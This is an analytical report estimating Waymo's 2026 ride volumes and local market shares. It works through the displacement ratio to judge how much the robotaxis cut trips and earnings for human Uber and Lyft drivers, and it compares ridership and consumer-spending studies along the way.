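# What Waymo's 500,000 Weekly Rides Mean for Human Ride-Hail Drivers, Uber and Lyft

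## Waymo's March 2026 figure and how ride-hail drivers are paid

Ride-hail means car rides that passengers book through an app. Uber and Lyft, whose drivers supply their own cars, have most of the business in the United States. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, offers much the same service with robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver. It has charged for rides since December 2018, according to CleanTechnica (2024). For years it gave so few rides that Uber and Lyft drivers probably had little reason to notice, but that has changed in some cities. In most places Waymo's app competes with Uber's and Lyft's, but in Austin and Atlanta its cars pick up passengers who booked through Uber.

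In late March 2026 Waymo announced on X that it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week. That is about 50 rides a minute across some ten American cities, according to Oh in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Alphabet's chief executive repeated the figure to investors in April and added that Waymo had just opened in Nashville, its eleventh city (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). Almost all the robotaxis that might take work from American drivers at that time were Waymo's. Levin, in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, described Zoox as running pilots in Las Vegas and San Francisco, and Tesla as operating only in Austin, with a human safety monitor still in most of its cars.

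Waymo's ridership grew quickly to reach this figure. In May 2024 Waymo reported 50,000 paid trips a week, all in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. In April 2025 Pichai (2025) put the number at more than 250,000, five times that of a year earlier. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth*, which announced a $16 billion investment in February 2026, reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas and 15 million over the whole of 2025. The weekly figure reached 500,000 in March. Proportional growth had slowed from a factor of five in one year to a factor of two in the next eleven months, but the number of weekly rides added was if anything larger, rising from about 200,000 to about 250,000.

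These figures are all minimums, and they are somewhat dated. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed on 28 January with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service in that state, had already put weekly trips above 450,000. The "more than 400,000" reported in February was therefore out of date when it appeared, and the apparent increase of 100,000 weekly rides in about a month probably did not happen.

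Oh reports that Waymo had more than 3,000 cars in December 2025. Dividing the March rides by that number gives about 24 rides per car per day, which is presumably too high because Waymo was still adding cars. With 3,500 cars, the figure would be about 20. Either way, a robotaxi gives more rides in a day than most drivers could in an ordinary shift, since it has no driver who needs to go home.

### What counts as a paid ride

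The January filing comes closest to a definition. In it, Waymo counted "rider only" trips provided to paying members of the public in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas. "Rider only" means that the car has no human driver, not even a Waymo employee ready to take over. In January, Waymo's public service in Georgia and Texas operated only in Atlanta and Austin, where riders booked through Uber. The January total must therefore have included rides booked on Uber's app, and there is no reason to think that Waymo excluded them from the March figure.

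A ride is one trip, however many people are in the car. The word "paid" should exclude trips for which Waymo charged nothing, but Pichai left it out when he repeated the March figure. Passengers paid a fare on 95.5% of Waymo's California trips in the last quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a compilation of the company's state filings. If the 500,000 included free rides at the same rate, about 478,000 were paid. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainties in an estimate of the effect on drivers.

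### How riders book in the ten cities

It matters to drivers whether passengers book Waymo's cars through Waymo's app or Uber's, because Uber assigns trips on its app to both human drivers and Waymo's cars. In March 2026, passengers booked Waymo's cars as follows:

| City | How a rider booked a Waymo, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | Waymo's app or Uber's app |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo's app |
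| Los Angeles | Waymo's app |
| Miami | Waymo's app |
| Austin | Uber's app |
| Atlanta | Uber's app |
| Dallas | Waymo's app, by invitation at first |
| Houston | Waymo's app, by invitation at first |
| San Antonio | Waymo's app, by invitation at first |
| Orlando | Waymo's app, by invitation at first |

The last four cities had opened only in February. Waymo planned to open the service to everyone there later in the year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026), and has since done so in San Antonio (Waymo, 2026). In March, four of the ten cities still served only a restricted group of customers, so most of the 500,000 rides must have come from the other six.

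Waymo's arrangement with Uber in Phoenix ended in May 2026, after nearly three years. Neither company announced it, but riders noticed that the cars had vanished from Uber's app. *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (Popa, 2026) reported on 29 June that both companies had confirmed the split, and *Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix* (Washenko, 2026) carried the same news that day. Waymo moved the cars back into its own Phoenix fleet, which also makes deliveries for DoorDash. Those trips carry no rider, so they are presumably not counted as rides. Uber said it was preparing a robotaxi service in Phoenix with another, unnamed partner. Phoenix had been the only city where Waymo rides were available through both Waymo's app and Uber's, so every city in the table now has only one of the two.

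Riders in Austin and Atlanta cannot specifically request a Waymo. According to Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026), a rider who requests UberX or one of three other ordinary ride types may be offered a Waymo at the same price. A rider who declines the offer or does not respond gets a human driver. Requests for larger cars, shared rides and the premium service go only to human drivers. *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026) reports that this arrangement will last until January 2028, when Waymo is due to launch its own app in both cities.

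### How a driver earns

Uber and Lyft treat their drivers as independent contractors, not employees. Drivers log in and out of the app whenever they choose. The app offers them trips one at a time, in most places with the payment stated in advance, and they accept or decline each one. The company collects the fare from the rider, pays the driver for the trip and keeps the difference. Drivers also receive tips and occasional bonuses. From these earnings they must cover fuel or charging, insurance, repairs and the car's loss of value, and they get no paid leave or overtime.

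Drivers also normally earn nothing between dropping off one passenger and accepting the next request, though they may collect a small fee when a passenger is late to the kerb. California's pay floor does little to protect drivers in San Francisco and Los Angeles from a shortage of trips, because it does not cover time spent waiting for a request. Under Proposition 22, which the state's voters approved in 2020, the companies must pay at least 120% of the local minimum wage, plus an allowance per mile, for the time from accepting a request to finishing the ride. A driver who gets half as many requests is guaranteed the same rate per minute of driving, but for half as many minutes.

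Two measures describe how busy a driver is. Trips per hour is the number of completed trips divided by the hours the driver is logged in to the app. Utilisation is the share of that logged-in time which the driver spends on trips. (Researchers differ on whether the drive to the pickup belongs in it; in the example below it does.) If hourly gross pay is what the platform pays a driver per logged-in hour, before car costs and without tips, then

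hourly gross pay = trips per hour × average pay per trip

and

trips per hour = utilisation × 60 ÷ average minutes per trip.

Suppose a driver logs in for eight hours and completes 16 trips, each taking 20 minutes and paying $12. These numbers are illustrative, not averages from any city. The driver averages two trips an hour and takes in $192, or $24 an hour. Trips fill 320 of the 480 minutes, so utilisation is 67%.

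If robotaxis take two of the sixteen passengers and no other requests fill the gaps, the driver's remaining 14 trips still pay $12 each. The driver takes in $168, or $21 an hour, and utilisation drops to 58%. Hourly pay has fallen by an eighth, but a driver who looked only at the payment on each offer would not notice.

The driver's earnings after costs fall by more, because some of those costs don't depend on the number of trips. If the car costs $3 a trip in fuel and wear, plus $16 a day in insurance and other fixed expenses, the driver keeps $128 on the fuller day, or $16 an hour. On the thinner day, with two fewer trips, the driver keeps $110, or $13.75 an hour, a drop of 14%.

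A real driver might not work exactly eight hours. At 1.75 trips per hour, 16 trips take a little over nine hours, and a driver who needs the $192 may work that long. Another driver may log out, which leaves more requests for those who remain and raises their trips per hour again. The same loss of trips can therefore lower hourly pay, lengthen working days or reduce the number of drivers, and a record of hourly pay alone would miss part of the effect. Pay per trip may also fall, because when more drivers are idle, the platforms have less reason to offer the higher rates they use to attract drivers at busy times.

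### Waymo's rides beside Uber's worldwide total

Uber recorded roughly 13.5 billion trips worldwide in 2025, about 900 for every one of Waymo's 15 million rides that year. Even at its March 2026 rate, Waymo would provide 26 million rides in a year, or 0.2% of Uber's 2025 total. Waymo may well have been too small to matter to Uber's business as a whole in 2025.

Uber's total is a poor measure of what drivers stand to lose, because it includes food deliveries and rides in São Paulo and Delhi that a driver in San Francisco or Phoenix could never have taken. Such a driver stands to lose trips inside Waymo's service area, the part of a metropolitan area where Waymo picks up and drops off riders. Waymo has only a few of these areas. According to Robotaxi Tracker, Californians requested 3.9 million Waymo trips in the last quarter of 2025, and Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of them. That is around 280,000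 trips a week in two regions, the San Francisco Bay Area and greater Los Angeles, and probably more than half of Waymo's national total at the time. As an invented example, if riders in a city take a million ride-hail trips a week and Waymo carries 150,000 of them, Waymo has 15% of that city's ride-hail trips, regardless of how many meals Uber delivers elsewhere.

Drivers who work outside Waymo's service area can also lose trips. Drivers choose where to work as well as when, and those who find fewer passengers in the centre can move outward and compete for trips there. Uber tells people in Austin and Atlanta that drivers serving riders outside Waymo's area should see no effect on their requests, but this assumes that other drivers stay where they are. Figures for the service area alone would therefore understate how widely the loss spreads.

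An estimate of the effect on drivers therefore starts with Waymo's share of all ride-hail trips in each city. The next step is to estimate the fraction of Waymo's rides that a human driver would otherwise have carried, since some passengers would have taken a bus, driven themselves or stayed at home. Dividing those lost trips among the drivers who are logged in gives the change in trips per hour, and from that the change in hours and pay, which can be checked against drivers' earnings records. The effect on Uber and Lyft has to be estimated separately, because a lost ride that costs a driver $12 may cost Uber nothing if the passenger booked the Waymo through Uber. It makes sense to estimate the effect of a larger fleet only after these steps.

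## Working out Waymo's share of rides in each city

Waymo's share of the ride-hail trips in an area is its own rides divided by everyone's. If W is Waymo's weekly rides there and H is the weekly trips that Uber's and Lyft's drivers complete, then

s = W ÷ (W + H).

W and H have to cover the same area and, as nearly as possible, the same weeks. This is hard because Waymo announces W for the whole country, and Uber and Lyft do not publish H by city. California is a partial exception because the state requires Waymo to report its rides.

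### Splitting the national total

Waymo files a quarterly report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which posts a public copy. Each report is due a month after the quarter ends, according to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of these reports, and it blacks out fields including the trips in each census tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood. The public copies therefore provide a dependable monthly total for the state but no breakdown by city.

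Waymo gave 330,400 rides a week in California in April 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). This is about two thirds of the 500,000 that Waymo had announced a few weeks earlier. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the California filings include a few free rides and the 500,000 was a minimum. But April's rate was the state's highest up to then, so its rate in late March was presumably no higher. Waymo's eight cities outside California therefore probably accounted for at least 170,000 of the weekly rides.

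Each city's share of Waymo's fleet gives a rough estimate of its share of those rides. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a breakdown of the fleet by city that Bloomberg published in September 2026, with Waymo as the source. It adds up to at least 3,800 cars. A recall notice from earlier in the year by the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), supports a total of about that size. It listed 3,871 Waymo cars and covered only those capable of driving on freeways without a driver.

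The third column below estimates rides by dividing California's 330,400 between its two regions, and the other 170,000 among the eight remaining cities, in proportion to the number of cars in each. This assumes that cars within each group are equally busy, and it uses September fleet sizes to divide spring rides. The last column gives figures from Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, a private analyst's profile that covers only the three largest markets.

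| Area | Cars, September 2026 | Weekly rides, spring 2026, estimated from fleet | Sacra's estimate of weekly rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | 190,000 | 250,000 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | 140,000 | 90,000 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 59,000 | 100,000 |
| Austin | over 300 | 35,000 | – |
| Atlanta | over 200 | 24,000 | – |
| Miami | over 200 | 24,000 | – |
| Dallas | 100 | 12,000 | – |
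| Orlando | over 50 | 6,000 | – |
| Houston | over 50 | 6,000 | – |
| San Antonio | dozens (taken as 40) | 5,000 | – |

Sacra's two Californian figures add up to 340,000, close to the official count, so the disagreement is only over how to divide the rides between the Bay Area and Los Angeles. By Sacra's numbers, each car would give about 30 rides a day in the Bay Area and about 14 in Los Angeles. Some difference is likely because Los Angeles is more spread out, and the true split may well lie between the two columns. The estimates for Phoenix are even less certain because there is no regulator's count to constrain them.

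The figures for the last four cities are probably too high, because Waymo's service there was still invitation-only in March and the fleets have presumably grown since then. Any rides wrongly assigned to those four cities belong mostly to Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and Miami.

### Choosing what to divide by

H is the less certain number. A common working figure is that Uber and Lyft carry 300 to 320 million trips a year in California, or about 6 million a week, but the regulator's published totals do not confirm it. *Regulating Transportation Network Companies in California* (Tsen and Curtis, 2025), a set of slides for state legislators, gives a total of more than 2.7 billion trips since 2013, which averages about 225 million a year. (The total covers all companies of this kind, but Uber and Lyft provide 99% of the trips, according to the legislator Tasha Boerner at a hearing transcribed by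 CalMatters (2025).) The average includes the industry's early years and the pandemic, so a current year could easily exceed it, but 300 to 320 million remains an assumption.

If H is 6 million weekly trips, Waymo's share of California ride-hail trips in April was 330,400 ÷ 6,330,400, or 5.2%. If H is the long-run average of about 4.3 million, the share was 7.1%.

That is of little use to a driver in San Francisco, since H includes every trip in Fresno and Bakersfield. The best denominator for drivers would be the number of trips that start inside Waymo's service area, and the records exist. According to Kjos's *The CPUC Adopts Final Decision Mandating Transparency for Transportation Companies*, the CPUC ordered the companies to release most of the trip data in their annual reports from 2021 through 2024. Lyft objected, and in July 2026 the CPUC's *Order Granting Limited Rehearing of Decision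 25-08-035* reopened part of the matter.

A small state fee offers a way around this for a few counties. California collects ten cents on every Uber or Lyft trip that starts in the state to pay for rides in wheelchair-accessible cars, according to CPUC's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Access for All Program* (2025). A company that spends its own money on such rides can deduct the cost from the fees it owes. It presumably cannot deduct more than it owes, so each dollar deducted in a county implies that at least ten trips started there.

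For the third quarter of 2025, Huneycutt (2026), in *TNC Access for All Advice Letter 37A Disposition*, approved deductions for Uber of $573,100.90 in San Francisco and $242,431.20 in San Mateo County, just to the south, which imply at least 5.7 million and 2.4 million trips. Lyft (2026) requested $285,597.50 in San Francisco for the fourth quarter, which implies another 2.9 million. Although Lyft's figure is from a quarter later, the three amounts together suggest at least 11 million trips a quarter from the two counties, or about 840,000 a week.

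This puts an approximate ceiling on Waymo's share. If all of its 190,000 to 250,000 weekly Bay Area rides had started in those two counties, Waymo would have had 18% to 23% of the trips. The real share should be lower, because Waymo also serves Silicon Valley, outside both counties, and because the 840,000 is a minimum.

The same method works for Los Angeles County, though with more guesswork. Lyft requested $797,421.35 there, which implies about 600,000 trips a week. If Uber, the larger company nationally, provided at least as many, the two companies' drivers completed at least 1.2 million. Waymo's 90,000 to 140,000 rides would have been at most 7% to 10% of the county's total.

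### Why YipitData's shares are higher

YipitData, a firm that tracks consumer spending, estimated Waymo's share of gross bookings, the total that riders pay, at 15% in San Francisco, 15% in Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix in June 2026. In recent months the shares had reached 16%, 17% and 19% respectively. These shares are about three times the statewide share. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, relays the estimates from Business Insider.

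Most of the gap is probably due to the figures covering different areas. Darth Sahara points out that the area covered by the San Francisco figure changed as Waymo extended its service, which suggests that YipitData bases its boundaries on where Waymo operates. In September Waymo served just over 120 square miles of greater Los Angeles, while the county covers about 4,000. The same rides can be 15% of business within Waymo's service area and well under 10% across the county.

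The statewide and local figures can both be right. If Waymo's 330,400 weekly rides in California were 15% of all ride-hail trips in the parts of the state it served, those areas had 2.2 million trips a week. Human drivers would have completed nearly 1.9 million of them, or 31% of the 6 million assumed for the state. About a third of California's Uber and Lyft trips could quite plausibly start in and around the middle of its two largest urban regions.

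Bookings also differ from trips, and a driver's day depends on trips. Let b be Waymo's share of gross bookings, and let r be the average price of a Waymo ride divided by that of a ride with a driver. Then

share of trips = b ÷ (b + r × (1 − b)).

If b is 15% and average prices are equal, Waymo's share of trips is also 15%. That share falls to 12.8% if a Waymo ride costs 20% more on average, and rises to 18.1% if it costs 20% less. The average price depends on distance as well as the rate per mile, and Waymo's rides are short. They averaged 3.93 miles with a passenger aboard in California in the second quarter, according to Hubbard. Waymo could charge more than Uber for the same journey and still take in less per ride if Uber's drivers get more of the long airport trips.

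Finally, the sources collect their data differently. Waymo's filings count every completed ride but don't cover Uber or Lyft. YipitData analyses emailed receipts from a panel of people, so its data cover all three companies but only a sample of riders. In the notes to its study of Uber riders who started using Waymo, YipitData acknowledges the limits of tracing people by email address. The study also excludes Waymo rides that Uber billed.

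If the market shares follow that rule too, Waymo's measured share in Phoenix would have risen when its cars left Uber's app there in May 2026, even if no riders had switched between human-driven cars and Waymo's. In Austin and Atlanta, where every Waymo ride goes through Uber, the panel would miss Waymo's rides entirely. The only figures for those two cities are the fleet-based estimates of W in the table above, and there is no local H to compare them with.

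A reasonable starting value for Waymo's share in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix is about 15% of trips inside the area it serves, with a range of 13% to 18% because prices are uncertain. The 15% figure is below the maximum that the fee records imply for the Bay Area. It also matches the share in the invented city, where Waymo carries 150,000 of the million ride-hail trips each week.

### The 25% and 27% of 2025

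Higher figures for San Francisco still circulate. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (June 2025) reported that Waymo had 27% of the city's market, citing YipitData. Underscore SF (2025), a local website, reported that Waymo's share of gross bookings rose from almost nothing in August 2023 to more than 25% in April 2025, passing Lyft's. The site suggested that Waymo might overtake Uber by early 2026.

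Waymo's rides in California were 50% higher in September 2026 than in September 2025, so the gap between the 27% figure and the 15% for June 2026 is very unlikely to mean that the company lost nearly half its share in a year.

A change in area explains it better. The 2025 share applied inside Waymo's San Francisco operating zone, according to New Market Pitch's *How's Waymo doing these days?*, a secondary source. San Francisco covers about 47 square miles. By September 2026, Waymo's Bay Area service covered more than 330 square miles, much of it suburban, where Waymo was newer and people had more reason to own a car.

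Suppose riders take 500,000 trips a week in the original zone and Waymo carries 27% of them, or 135,000. It then expands into suburbs where riders take another 600,000 trips a week, and it carries 5% of those, or 30,000. Waymo's weekly rides rise 22% to 165,000, but its share of trips across the combined area is 15%, down from 27%. A driver who works only in the original zone is no better off, because Waymo still carries 27% of the trips there.

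These numbers are made up. Waymo's share of rides in the original zone may have risen or fallen since 2025, so the old estimates should not go into a calculation for 2026. They are still useful evidence of how large a share Waymo can gain in a dense city within two years.

### Waymo's volume since March 2026

Waymo's growth became uneven after the March announcement. On 21 May it paused all freeway rides after its cars had driven into construction zones. The pause affected San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, and Waymo also paused all service in Atlanta while it worked on how its cars detect flooded roads (Tolomia, 2026). Freeway rides began to return at the end of July.

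California's weekly count fell from 330,400 in April to about 315,000 in June, and then to an average of about 288,000 over July and August. In September it rose to about 357,000, the highest rate so far. Hubbard notes that the dip coincides with the freeway pause, which could explain it, since cars confined to surface streets are slow over long distances and some riders would have gone back to Uber or Lyft. But the average ride in the third quarter was longer than even in May, although freeways were open for only part of the quarter, so something besides freeway access probably lengthened rides. Hubbard suggests airport trips and a larger service area.

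If Waymo's riders went back to human drivers during the freeway pause, those drivers' trips per hour should have recovered a little in July and August in the cities that lost freeway routes, then fallen again in September. The pause may also partly explain why Waymo's June market shares were below their recent highs, because losing its longer and more expensive rides would have cut its share of bookings by more than its share of trips.

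Waymo still kept expanding, opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September. That brought it to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In a second freeway stoppage, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, after new incidents at a construction site and a police roadblock, and the company then suspended freeway rides in all its markets. The CPUC filing that covers those weeks is not due until February 2027.

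The latest national figure is from November, when Waymo said it was still providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). That is almost the same as the March figure. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, points out that Alphabet gave no weekly number on its July and October earnings calls.

Waymo's true volume was probably somewhat higher by then. If California still had two thirds of the rides in September, the national total was about 540,000 a week. FutureSearch estimates between 550,000 and 700,000, mainly because Waymo's driverless miles and its fleet had both grown, though neither is a count of passengers. (Waymo's empty miles rose quickly over the summer.)

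Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month, more than 900,000 a week, looks much too high. It starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area alone and scales that up by fleet size. But 1.4 million is almost certainly the statewide number, because the filings, as recorded in Platform Aeronaut's *Operating activity*, show 1,454,991 rides in May and 1,348,926 in June for all of California. California had about 55% of the cars, so scaling up from the statewide number gives about 2.5 million rides a month, or a little under 600,000 a week.

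### Common errors

The most important error for drivers is applying an average for a large area to a small one. A San Francisco driver who relied on the statewide 5% would expect to lose about a third as many trips as the local share implies. A driver in Fresno would expect to lose trips even though Waymo has no service there. A national average would be even more misleading, since two thirds of the rides were in one state.

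When Waymo expands its service area, its measured share should fall at first, because all Uber and Lyft trips in a new district enter H on the day it opens, before Waymo has won any riders there. News of an expansion is therefore not evidence of a larger share. In August CPUC (2026) approved Waymo's plan to serve more of northern and southern California. The area in Waymo's filings then grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18, while rides for the quarter fell by 3%. Lambert (2026) reported that in late October Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles in five metropolitan areas within a week.

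Single months are also misleading. In California, Waymo's business appeared to be declining in August, then grew by 24% in September. Between April and September, the weekly rate rose by 8%. May 2026 set a record for total rides, but Waymo gave slightly more rides per day in April, which is a day shorter. Comparing the same month in successive years avoids most of these problems if the earlier month was typical. July and August 2025 were not, because protests in Los Angeles had reduced ridership, so Hubbard prefers to compare the two Septembers.

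## Estimating how many Waymo rides would have gone to a driver

The displacement ratio, d, is the fraction of Waymo rides that a human ride-hail driver would otherwise have carried. If Waymo gives 150,000 rides a week in a city, and 90,000 of those would otherwise have been Uber or Lyft trips, d is 0.6.

The passengers on the other 60,000 rides might have gone by taxi, bus or train, driven their own cars, walked or stayed at home. (Lost taxi fares don't count towards d, which covers only people who drive for Uber and Lyft.) A University of California, Davis, study using surveys and travel diaries from 2018 and 2019 found that 47% of Uber and Lyft trips in California replaced public transport, carpooling, walking or cycling, and that almost 6% would not have happened without the services, according to Streetsblog SF's *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* (2024). These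 percentages are not an estimate of d, because Waymo's passengers can still call an Uber, but they do suggest that only a small share of a car service's trips are entirely new.

USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) reports a more recent survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, conducted between February and May 2026. In the past year, 5% had used a robotaxi and 28% had used an Uber or Lyft with a driver. The two groups had similar demographic profiles, so many robotaxi passengers are probably Uber or Lyft customers too, which would raise d. But 21% of women considered driverless services safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for services with a driver, while men rated the two about equally. Some women may take a Waymo when they would have refused a ride with a stranger, and those rides take no work from drivers. LAist reported that 91% of those surveyed travelled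 by private vehicle, so Waymo could also attract people who now drive.

### Calculating the trips that drivers lose

Let W again be Waymo's weekly rides in an area and H the trips that drivers complete there. Without Waymo, drivers would have completed H + dW trips. They have lost dW of them, so

share of human trips lost = dW ÷ (H + dW).

Dividing the top and bottom by W + H, the total number of ride-hail trips, puts this in terms of Waymo's share, s:

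share of human trips lost = ds ÷ (1 − s + ds).

In the invented city with a million weekly trips, Waymo carries 150,000 and drivers carry 850,000. If d is 0.6, drivers would have carried 940,000 without Waymo, so they have lost 90,000, or 9.6%. If s is only 5%, which is roughly Waymo's share across California, the same d gives a loss of 0.03 ÷ 0.98, or about 3%.

| Displacement ratio d | Human trips lost if s = 5% | Human trips lost if s = 15% |
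|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 9.6% |
| 0.7 | 3.6% | 11.0% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 13.7% |

The value of 0.6 is an assumption. Wells Fargo analysts made a similar one in June 2025. They expected 30% of Waymo's rides to be new to the industry and 70% to come from existing companies, according to *Google's Waymo seen capturing 10% of U.S. rideshare trips by 2030* (2025). That would make d about 0.7, but the bank chose the number for a forecast, so it isn't independent evidence. The analysts also expected robotaxi companies that arrived after Waymo to add very few new rides, so d for those companies would be closer to 1.

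Uncertainty about d affects the estimated loss more than uncertainty about Waymo's local share, s. Raising s from 13% to 18% with d fixed at 0.6 increases the loss from 8.2% to 11.6%, while raising d from 0.3 to 0.9 with s fixed at 15% increases it from 5.0% to 13.7%.

### Uber riders who started using Waymo

One way to estimate d is to follow individual riders and see whether they use Uber less once they start using Waymo. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) does this with emailed receipts from existing Uber riders in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. Of these riders, 268 first used Waymo's own app between July and December 2025, and 9,493 never rode in a Waymo. YipitData compared each group's rides in the first halves of 2025 and 2026, skipping the months in between, when the adopters started using Waymo.

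| | Waymo adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Rides per person, first half of 2025 | 22.8 | 12.9 |
| Rides per person, first half of 2026 | 25.3 | 11.4 |
| Change in all rides | +11.0% | −11.6% |
| Change in Uber trips | −13.8% | −13.2% |

The table includes rides on Uber, Lyft and Waymo. Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate in both groups, so YipitData sees no sign of a drop due to Waymo. Taken at face value, this suggests that nearly all of Waymo's rides were additional to Uber's and that d is close to zero.

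That leaves out Lyft. The adopters averaged 18.6 Uber trips in the first half of 2025, so they must have taken about 4.2 Lyft trips. A year later they took about 16 Uber trips, and their other 9.3 rides were with Lyft or Waymo. They took about five Waymo rides each if they used Lyft as much as before, and more than nine if they gave up Lyft entirely.

The estimate also depends on how many rides the adopters would have taken without Waymo. If their total had fallen at the same rate as the non-adopters', it would have been about 20.1. If it had stayed the same, it would have been 22.8. Subtracting the trips they actually took with drivers gives the number that drivers lost, and dividing that by the number of Waymo rides gives d:

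| Adopters' rides without Waymo | d if Lyft trips did not change | d if Lyft trips fell to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Fell like the non-adopters' | about 0 | 0.4 |
| Stayed the same | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The second row is probably closer to the truth. The non-adopters include people who moved away, bought a car or lost interest in ride-hail during the year. The adopters all first used Waymo in the second half of 2025, so they were all still hailing rides then. Their rides would therefore probably have fallen less than the non-adopters' even without Waymo. An assumed d of 0.6 is compatible with this study, although YipitData describes its results only as associations.

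The adopters had also taken 72% more Uber trips than the non-adopters before trying Waymo, and people who ride less may use Waymo differently. The study leaves out people who had never used Uber before they tried Waymo, and those people's rides are the least likely to otherwise have gone to a driver. With only 268 adopters, the average change in rides is also imprecise. If the change varied between adopters with a standard deviation of 20, which is a guess, the standard error of the average would be about 1.2 rides, or half the measured increase.

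Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025*, which uses credit card data, reaches a different conclusion. Uber users spent an average of $189 on Uber in the quarter before their first Waymo purchase and $174 four quarters after it, which Earnest reports as a 7.5% drop. Earnest had no comparison group.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, people used Uber less after they started using Waymo, and the drop was larger in YipitData's panel. YipitData discounts its drop because other people's Uber trips fell too, while Earnest Analytics attributes the drop it found to Waymo. The studies also measure different things in different periods. Earnest counted dollars, so a rise in Uber's fares would hide some of the lost trips. Its data ran to January 2025, so anyone it tracked for four quarters after they started using Waymo must have started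 by about the beginning of 2024, when Waymo was much smaller.

Earnest's figures give some idea of what might have happened without Waymo. The same customers' spending on Uber had risen 7.2% in the year before they tried Waymo, from about $176 a quarter. If it had kept rising at that rate, it would have reached about $203, and their actual spending of $174 is 14% below that. But people may be more likely to try a new car service when they are taking more rides than usual, perhaps after selling a car, and then return to their usual habits. Their Uber spending might have gone back to about $176 even without Waymo, in which case Waymo cost Uber almost nothing.

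Earnest Analytics also argues from market shares. Between the end of 2023 and January 2025, Uber's share of San Francisco ride-hail spending fell from 63% to just under 55%, and Lyft's fell from 35% to 31%. Waymo reached 14%. We can't tell from these changes where Waymo's riders came from, because shares have to add up to 100%. Suppose riders originally spent $63 on Uber, $35 on Lyft and $2 on Waymo, and then spent an extra $14 on Waymo without spending less on the others. The shares would become 55%, 31% and 14%, almost exactly what Earnest found. The shares would be the same if total spending had stayed at $100 and all of Waymo's growth had come from Uber and Lyft.

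### Whether robotaxis enlarge the market

Uber argues that robotaxis bring in new business. Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Autonomous Vehicles Spotlight* (2026), published for investors in February, reports that its trip growth accelerated in Austin and Atlanta after robotaxis joined its app there. Growth in first-time riders sped up by nine percentage points and growth in trips per rider by three. In San Francisco, where Waymo competed with it, Uber's trips grew faster than in the rest of the country. Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, similarly told shareholders that rides with Lyft drivers grew almost 10% in the San Francisco region in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, faster than in comparable cities.

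Drivers can lose trips to Waymo even while their total number of trips rises. This could be true in San Francisco even if both companies grew there, which would mean only that neither grew solely by taking the other's riders. Suppose drivers in the invented city completed 800,000 trips a week in the year before Waymo arrived and 850,000 in the year after. Uber and Lyft could truthfully report that trips with drivers grew by 6%. If those trips would have grown by 6% without Waymo, none of Waymo's 150,000 rides would have gone to a driver, and d is zero. If they would have grown by 17.5%, to 940,000, drivers lost 90,000 trips to Waymo, and d is 0.6.

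Growth is therefore informative only when compared with a good estimate of what would have happened without Waymo. Uber and Lyft both offer a comparison with other cities, which helps somewhat. If San Francisco were otherwise an ordinary city, faster growth there would be good evidence against a high d. However, Waymo has reason to put its cars where demand for rides is already strong or rising, and demand there would grow faster even without robotaxis.

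The evidence from Austin and Atlanta is even weaker for estimating d. The total there includes Waymo's own rides, so it could grow even if drivers completed fewer trips. Uber also compares the robotaxi zones in those two cities with everything within the city limits of its 20 largest American markets. A busy central zone may grow at a different rate from a whole city for reasons unrelated to Waymo.

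Lower fares, funded by insurance savings, are another possible cause of growth in 2026. On Uber's earnings call in May, an analyst asked about the early benefits of those savings in Los Angeles and San Francisco (MarketBeat, 2026). If Uber used the savings to lower fares, it would have attracted riders in the places where Waymo is largest.

Uber reported growth even though the riders in YipitData's panel used it less, partly because Uber's total includes new customers, while the panel followed only people who were already using Uber at the start. Some of them stopped, and the panel didn't add new riders to replace them. This is another reason to doubt that Waymo's adopters would have cut their Uber trips by 13% without Waymo.

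Uber says robotaxis should enlarge the market because more cars mean shorter waits and lower prices, which lead people to ride more. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) offers independent support for part of this. It examines a natural experiment at Lyft in which a floor under drivers' earnings led to more driver activity. Riders then opened the app more often and completed more of the rides they requested, mostly in a small number of very busy areas. The same could happen in Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo's cars add to the supply on Uber's app. The finding applies less well to San Francisco, where an extra Waymo doesn't directly shorten the wait for someone who opens Uber.

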